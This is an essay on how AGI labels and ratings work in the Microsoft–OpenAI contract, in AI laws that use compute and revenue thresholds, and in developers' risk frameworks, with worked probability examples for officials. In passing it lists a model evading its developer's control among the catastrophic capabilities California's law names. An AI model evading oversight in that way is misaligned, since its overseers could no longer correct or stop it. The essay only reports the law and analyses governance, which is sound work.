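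A label can also draw attention to a change that is easy to miss in a list of scores. Todd doesn't think AGI has arrived, but he accepts that calling Claude Opus 4.6 an AGI would highlight how much more general it is than earlier systems. He still sees a good reason to reserve a word for the human level. An AI that can do only part of what people do remains a tool that makes them more productive, while one that can do almost everything would be more like an addition to the workforce, with much larger effects on economic growth. He worries that if the word is used too early, people will see that life is much the same, conclude that AGI was never a big deal and become complacent.

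The label works as a summary only if readers know what it summarizes. According to Todd, only about 10% of the public, and 70% of people at the biggest AI conference, seemed to know what the letters AGI stand for. A rater writing for the public would do better to add a sentence about what the model can and can't do, such as "it can write a working program in an afternoon, but nobody should leave it in charge of a project for a week."

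Forecasts can be equally plain. Todd gives about a 25% chance that AI will be able to automate AI research and development before 2029. A reader with no technical training can understand that forecast, and will have a much better chance of checking it in 2029 than of checking whether "AGI" has arrived.

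## What a rating can decide in contracts, laws and safety policies

For almost seven years, part of Microsoft's deal with OpenAI depended on whether a system was judged to be AGI. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. The license would not cover a system that counted as AGI, so a declaration that AGI had arrived could have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's best model.

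The 2019 contract became public years later as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Sam Altman. techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's six member board will decide when we've attained AGI* adds that the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit board would decide when AGI had been reached. The board had a duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors, but it also governed the company that would benefit from the decision.

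### From a definition about work to one about profit

*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause through the companies' statements and press reports. One version appeared in an unpublished 2023 agreement, which The Information described in December 2024. Under that agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total.

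That seemed a long way off. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. But the reported test was whether the systems were capable of generating the profits, so OpenAI could perhaps have argued that a new model qualified before it had earned them.

Profit is easier to audit than "human-level" performance, but it is a poor measure of general intelligence. A narrow system that chooses advertisements could earn $100 billion, while a system that matches people at every cognitive task might earn much less if competitors sold equally good systems cheaply.

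OpenAI and Microsoft were still arguing about AGI in 2025. Slashdot's *What is AGI?* summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives thought they were close to declaring it. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, had dismissed self-proclaimed AGI milestones as "nonsensical benchmark hacking". METR's short guide *AGI* cites him for a different standard, economic growth of 10% a year. The world economy normally grows by about 3%, so a model could outperform people at most work years before growth reached that standard.

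### The expert panel

In a new agreement announced on October 28, OpenAI (2025) kept the right to declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. The verdict would no longer have ended all of Microsoft's rights:

| Term of the October 2025 agreement | Effect of an AGI verdict |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, including exclusive access to its models through Azure | end |
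| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | end once the panel verifies AGI |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | end once the panel verifies AGI, or in 2030 if that comes first |
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | continue through 2032, even for models built after AGI |
| Limit on the computing power Microsoft may use to develop AGI with OpenAI's technology | ends once AGI is declared |

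It's unclear how much Microsoft stood to lose before this change. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that an AGI declaration under the previous deal would have ended Microsoft's access. The Information's source had said in 2024 that Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. These accounts conflict if they describe the same right, but they could refer to different drafts or different kinds of technology.

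The panel was better than letting OpenAI decide alone, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out that the companies had published no definition, criteria or list of members. Two honest panels could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model if one required long-term memory and the other counted the office tasks it could do.

The panel would verify a declaration of AGI after OpenAI made one, and the announcement described no way for the panel or Microsoft to start the process. This protected Microsoft if OpenAI declared AGI too early, but the published terms included no remedy if OpenAI had an AGI and chose not to declare it.

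### What remains of the clause

Microsoft and OpenAI said in February 2026 that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether it had arrived were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again, and both published the same terms on April 27 (Microsoft, 2026; OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

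Willison concludes that the AGI clause is dead. This is the natural reading because the main payments and licenses now have fixed dates. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) also reports that the expert panel no longer exists. The companies' announcements don't mention the panel, and Aguilera Briones finds nothing in the public documents that shows whether it still has a role.

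The announcements also don't explain why the companies made the change. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* relays a report that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would violate its contract with OpenAI. If so, the companies may have dropped the clause as part of a wider deal about cloud services. Its removal isn't good evidence that they found AGI impossible to define, though they had plainly struggled to define it.

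### What an early or late verdict was worth

OpenAI generally stood to gain from an early AGI verdict under the 2025 terms. Its revenue share to Microsoft was reportedly about 20%, so if it had revenue of $50 billion in the year after a verified declaration, it would have kept about $10 billion that it otherwise owed Microsoft.

Microsoft's loss would have been smaller than that because it owned roughly 27% of OpenAI. If each dollar OpenAI saved made the company worth a dollar more, Microsoft's stake would have gained $2.7 billion, leaving it $7.3 billion worse off. An early verdict would also have lifted the limit on Microsoft's computing power, but Microsoft still had good reason to prefer a late one.

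Even without convincing a panel, OpenAI could use the threat of declaring AGI in negotiations, as long as Microsoft thought there was a reasonable chance that the panel would agree.

Either company's verdict may still be correct despite these interests. Aguilera Briones similarly argues that a definition written by a company that profits from the result may be right, but is less independent. A rater with a stake in the result is more likely to give the convenient verdict when it is wrong. Suppose an independent laboratory would declare AGI for 60% of the models that meet a definition and 10% of those that don't. Its declaration has a likelihood ratio of 6. If a company with money at stake would declare AGI for 90% and 60% respectively, the ratio is only 1.5, so its declaration is still evidence, but much weaker.

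A rating that goes against the rater's interest deserves more weight. When Altman said in August 2025 that GPT-5 lacked something important for AGI, OpenAI still had a contractual reason to say the opposite, which makes his statement a little more credible. But he may have given up little by saying so, because GPT-5 was nowhere near generating $100 billion in profit, and an obviously premature claim of AGI could have hurt OpenAI with customers and in court.

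A rater with a stake in the result can regain much of its lost credibility by letting someone else repeat the work. For example, OpenAI could give an outside laboratory the model, the tasks and the pass mark before anyone knows the result. If the laboratory reached the same rating, OpenAI's stake would matter far less.

### The laws use other triggers

Three of the best-known laws on powerful AI models are the EU AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. None of them uses DeepMind's levels, OpenAI's stages or a percentage of AGI. They rely mainly on how much computation went into training a model and, in the two American laws, on the size of the company:

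| Law | Training computation | Company size | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models with "systemic risk" | more than 10²⁵ operations | no minimum | August 2025 |
| California | more than 10²⁶ operations | extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | January 2026 |
| New York, as amended in 2026 | more than 10²⁶ operations | more than $500 million in annual revenue | January 2027 |

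The EU act comes closest to the language of AGI. It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. These criteria roughly match the breadth and depth axes of DeepMind's scheme, but the act doesn't set levels or compare models with human percentiles. GPT-4 would easily meet the act's definition, whether or not people consider it an AGI.

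The EU's stricter rules on systemic risk apply to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the EU compares models with one another instead of with people. It presumes that a model meets this standard if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, though the developer can contest this. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, using evidence such as benchmark results and the number of users.

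A rough calculation shows how the thresholds differ. Engineers often estimate training computation as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens in the training data. For a model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives:

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The EU would presume that this model carries systemic risk, but the model would be well below the threshold in California and New York. The laws classify it differently, just as AGI schemes do, but unlike with those schemes, anyone with the training records can see why.

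California's law also uses named capabilities to define the catastrophic risks that large developers must address in their published safety frameworks. These capabilities include giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and evading the developer's control. To count, a risk must also involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model can fall under the law without showing any of these abilities.

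### Why drafters may prefer computation and revenue

A developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, but can't rate the model on an AGI scale until there is something to test. A company's revenue is recorded in its accounts. Neither computation nor revenue depends on whether a grader thinks a voice sounds natural, or whether "most tasks" means 51% or 90%. A company can therefore find out fairly easily whether a rule based on either figure applies to it, and a court can check the answer.

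Training computation is only a rough measure of how dangerous a model is. Better training methods can produce the same ability with fewer operations. Some reasoning models perform much better when they use more computation to answer, as the o3 preview did on ARC-AGI-1, and a threshold based on training doesn't account for that improvement. A revenue threshold spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but a small company could still build a dangerous model.

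An AGI threshold would not clearly solve these problems, and it would create a new one. OpenAI stood to gain by declaring AGI early under the Microsoft agreement, but it would gain by declaring it late under a law that imposed costly duties on AGI. The same executives could then have reason to call a model an AGI in a contract dispute and tell a regulator that it is not.

It is probably best to combine the two kinds of trigger. Regulators can use computation to identify which models to examine, and tests of particular abilities can then determine which precautions each model needs. The EU's power to designate smaller models is a partial step towards this, since it lets officials act on what a model can do when the operation count is misleading.

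### Developers' risk categories

AI companies already use tests of particular abilities to choose safeguards. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model rated High could increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model rated Critical could create new routes to such harm, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

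Anthropic and Google DeepMind have had similar policies under different names. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 measures, which included tighter security against theft of the model and extra barriers to weapons-related help. DeepMind sets "critical capability levels" for dangerous abilities. It also developed the Levels of AGI scale but doesn't use it for this purpose.

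The categories don't match up neatly, because OpenAI's High describes a model's ability, while Anthropic's Level 3 describes a set of protections. Both policies connect a finding to an action, whereas OpenAI's five stages and DeepMind's Levels of AGI don't require anyone to act when a model moves up.

### GPT-5 was 57% of an AGI and High in biology

OpenAI treated GPT-5's reasoning model as High in biology and chemistry at its release in August 2025. A model reached that threshold if it could meaningfully help someone with only basic relevant training create a known biological or chemical threat. Two months later, Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5 at 57% on their AGI scale.

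These ratings are compatible because they measure different things. A person looking for help with a pathogen may need only scientific knowledge and clear instructions, and can keep notes if the model forgets the last conversation. Better hearing would raise GPT-5's AGI score without making it much more useful to that person.

A doubtful result also tends to lower an AGI score but raise a risk rating. GPT-5's AGI score of 57% counts only abilities it demonstrated. In biology, OpenAI applied the safeguards for the High risk level as a precaution, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model met that threshold. Anthropic did much the same with Claude Opus 4. So neither the High rating nor the 57% score proves whether GPT-5 could help a novice build a weapon.

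METR describes a similar contrast in other models. DeepMind rated ChatGPT and Gemini as Emerging AGI, but METR also cites OpenAI's documentation for o1, in which graders preferred recent models' instructions for making chemical and biological weapons to those of experts 72% of the time. A system can therefore outperform experts at one dangerous task while falling short of ordinary professionals at most others, although the graders' preference doesn't prove that a novice could follow the instructions in a laboratory.

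METR adds that the severe risks of AGI could come from earlier systems "to lesser degrees". That seems right on average, but it is little reassurance to an official, because a model that helps with only one stage of making a weapon could matter a great deal if a group couldn't manage that stage alone.

### When a rating changes a decision

Suppose an official is deciding whether to require a safeguard. It costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 10 units. If p is the probability that the loss will happen without it, the safeguard pays for itself when:

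10 × p > 1, or p > 10%

The official starts at 5%, which is odds of 1 to 19. The expected loss is then 0.5 units, so the safeguard isn't worth its cost. A new rating of the model arrives, and its effect depends on its likelihood ratio:

| Likelihood ratio | New odds | New probability | Expected loss | Require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 to 19 | 9.5% | 0.95 | no |
| 3 | 3 to 19 | 13.6% | 1.36 | yes |

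Both ratings are informative, but only the one with a ratio of 3 changes the decision, because the ratio must exceed 19/9, or about 2.1. An official can calculate this threshold before commissioning a rating. If no plausible result would have a ratio above 2.1, the rating can't justify the safeguard by itself, and the money would be better spent on another test.

The answer depends on the other numbers. If the official starts from 6% instead of 5%, a ratio of 2 gives 11.3%, which is above the 10% break-even probability. If the safeguard would prevent only half the loss, the break-even probability rises to 20%, and an official starting from 5% needs a ratio of 4.75. When the result is as close to break-even as 9.5% is to 10%, it makes more sense to look for better evidence or a cheaper safeguard than to argue over the difference.

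If the safeguard would instead prevent a much larger loss, say 100 units, it is worth requiring whenever the danger is more than 1% likely, so the official should require it from the start. A reassuring rating would justify removing it only if the ratio were below about 0.19. For a danger like a pandemic, a low AGI score is very unlikely to produce a ratio that low.

### Questions to ask before relying on a rating

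An official who receives a rating should be able to get answers to these questions:

- **What would we do differently if the rating were higher or lower?** If the answer is nothing, the rating may be interesting but it has no place in the decision.
- **Does it measure the ability we are worried about?** A biology test is more useful than an AGI level for deciding on biological safeguards.
- **Is this the system people will use?** A result without web access may say little about a product that has it.
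- **What does the rater gain from this answer?** If the rater has money at stake, someone without that interest should repeat at least part of the test.
- **Who can change the definition?** OpenAI and Microsoft could renegotiate theirs in private. A regulator that borrows a company's scale should fix the edition it is using, or the company could change the regulator's threshold by revising its own document.
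- **What happens if the raters disagree or never reach a verdict?** The rule needs a default, such as keeping the safeguard until a named body decides that it is safe to remove.
- **How much would a mistake cost in each direction?** An unnecessary safeguard may delay a useful product by a month, while a missing one could allow harm that nobody can undo.
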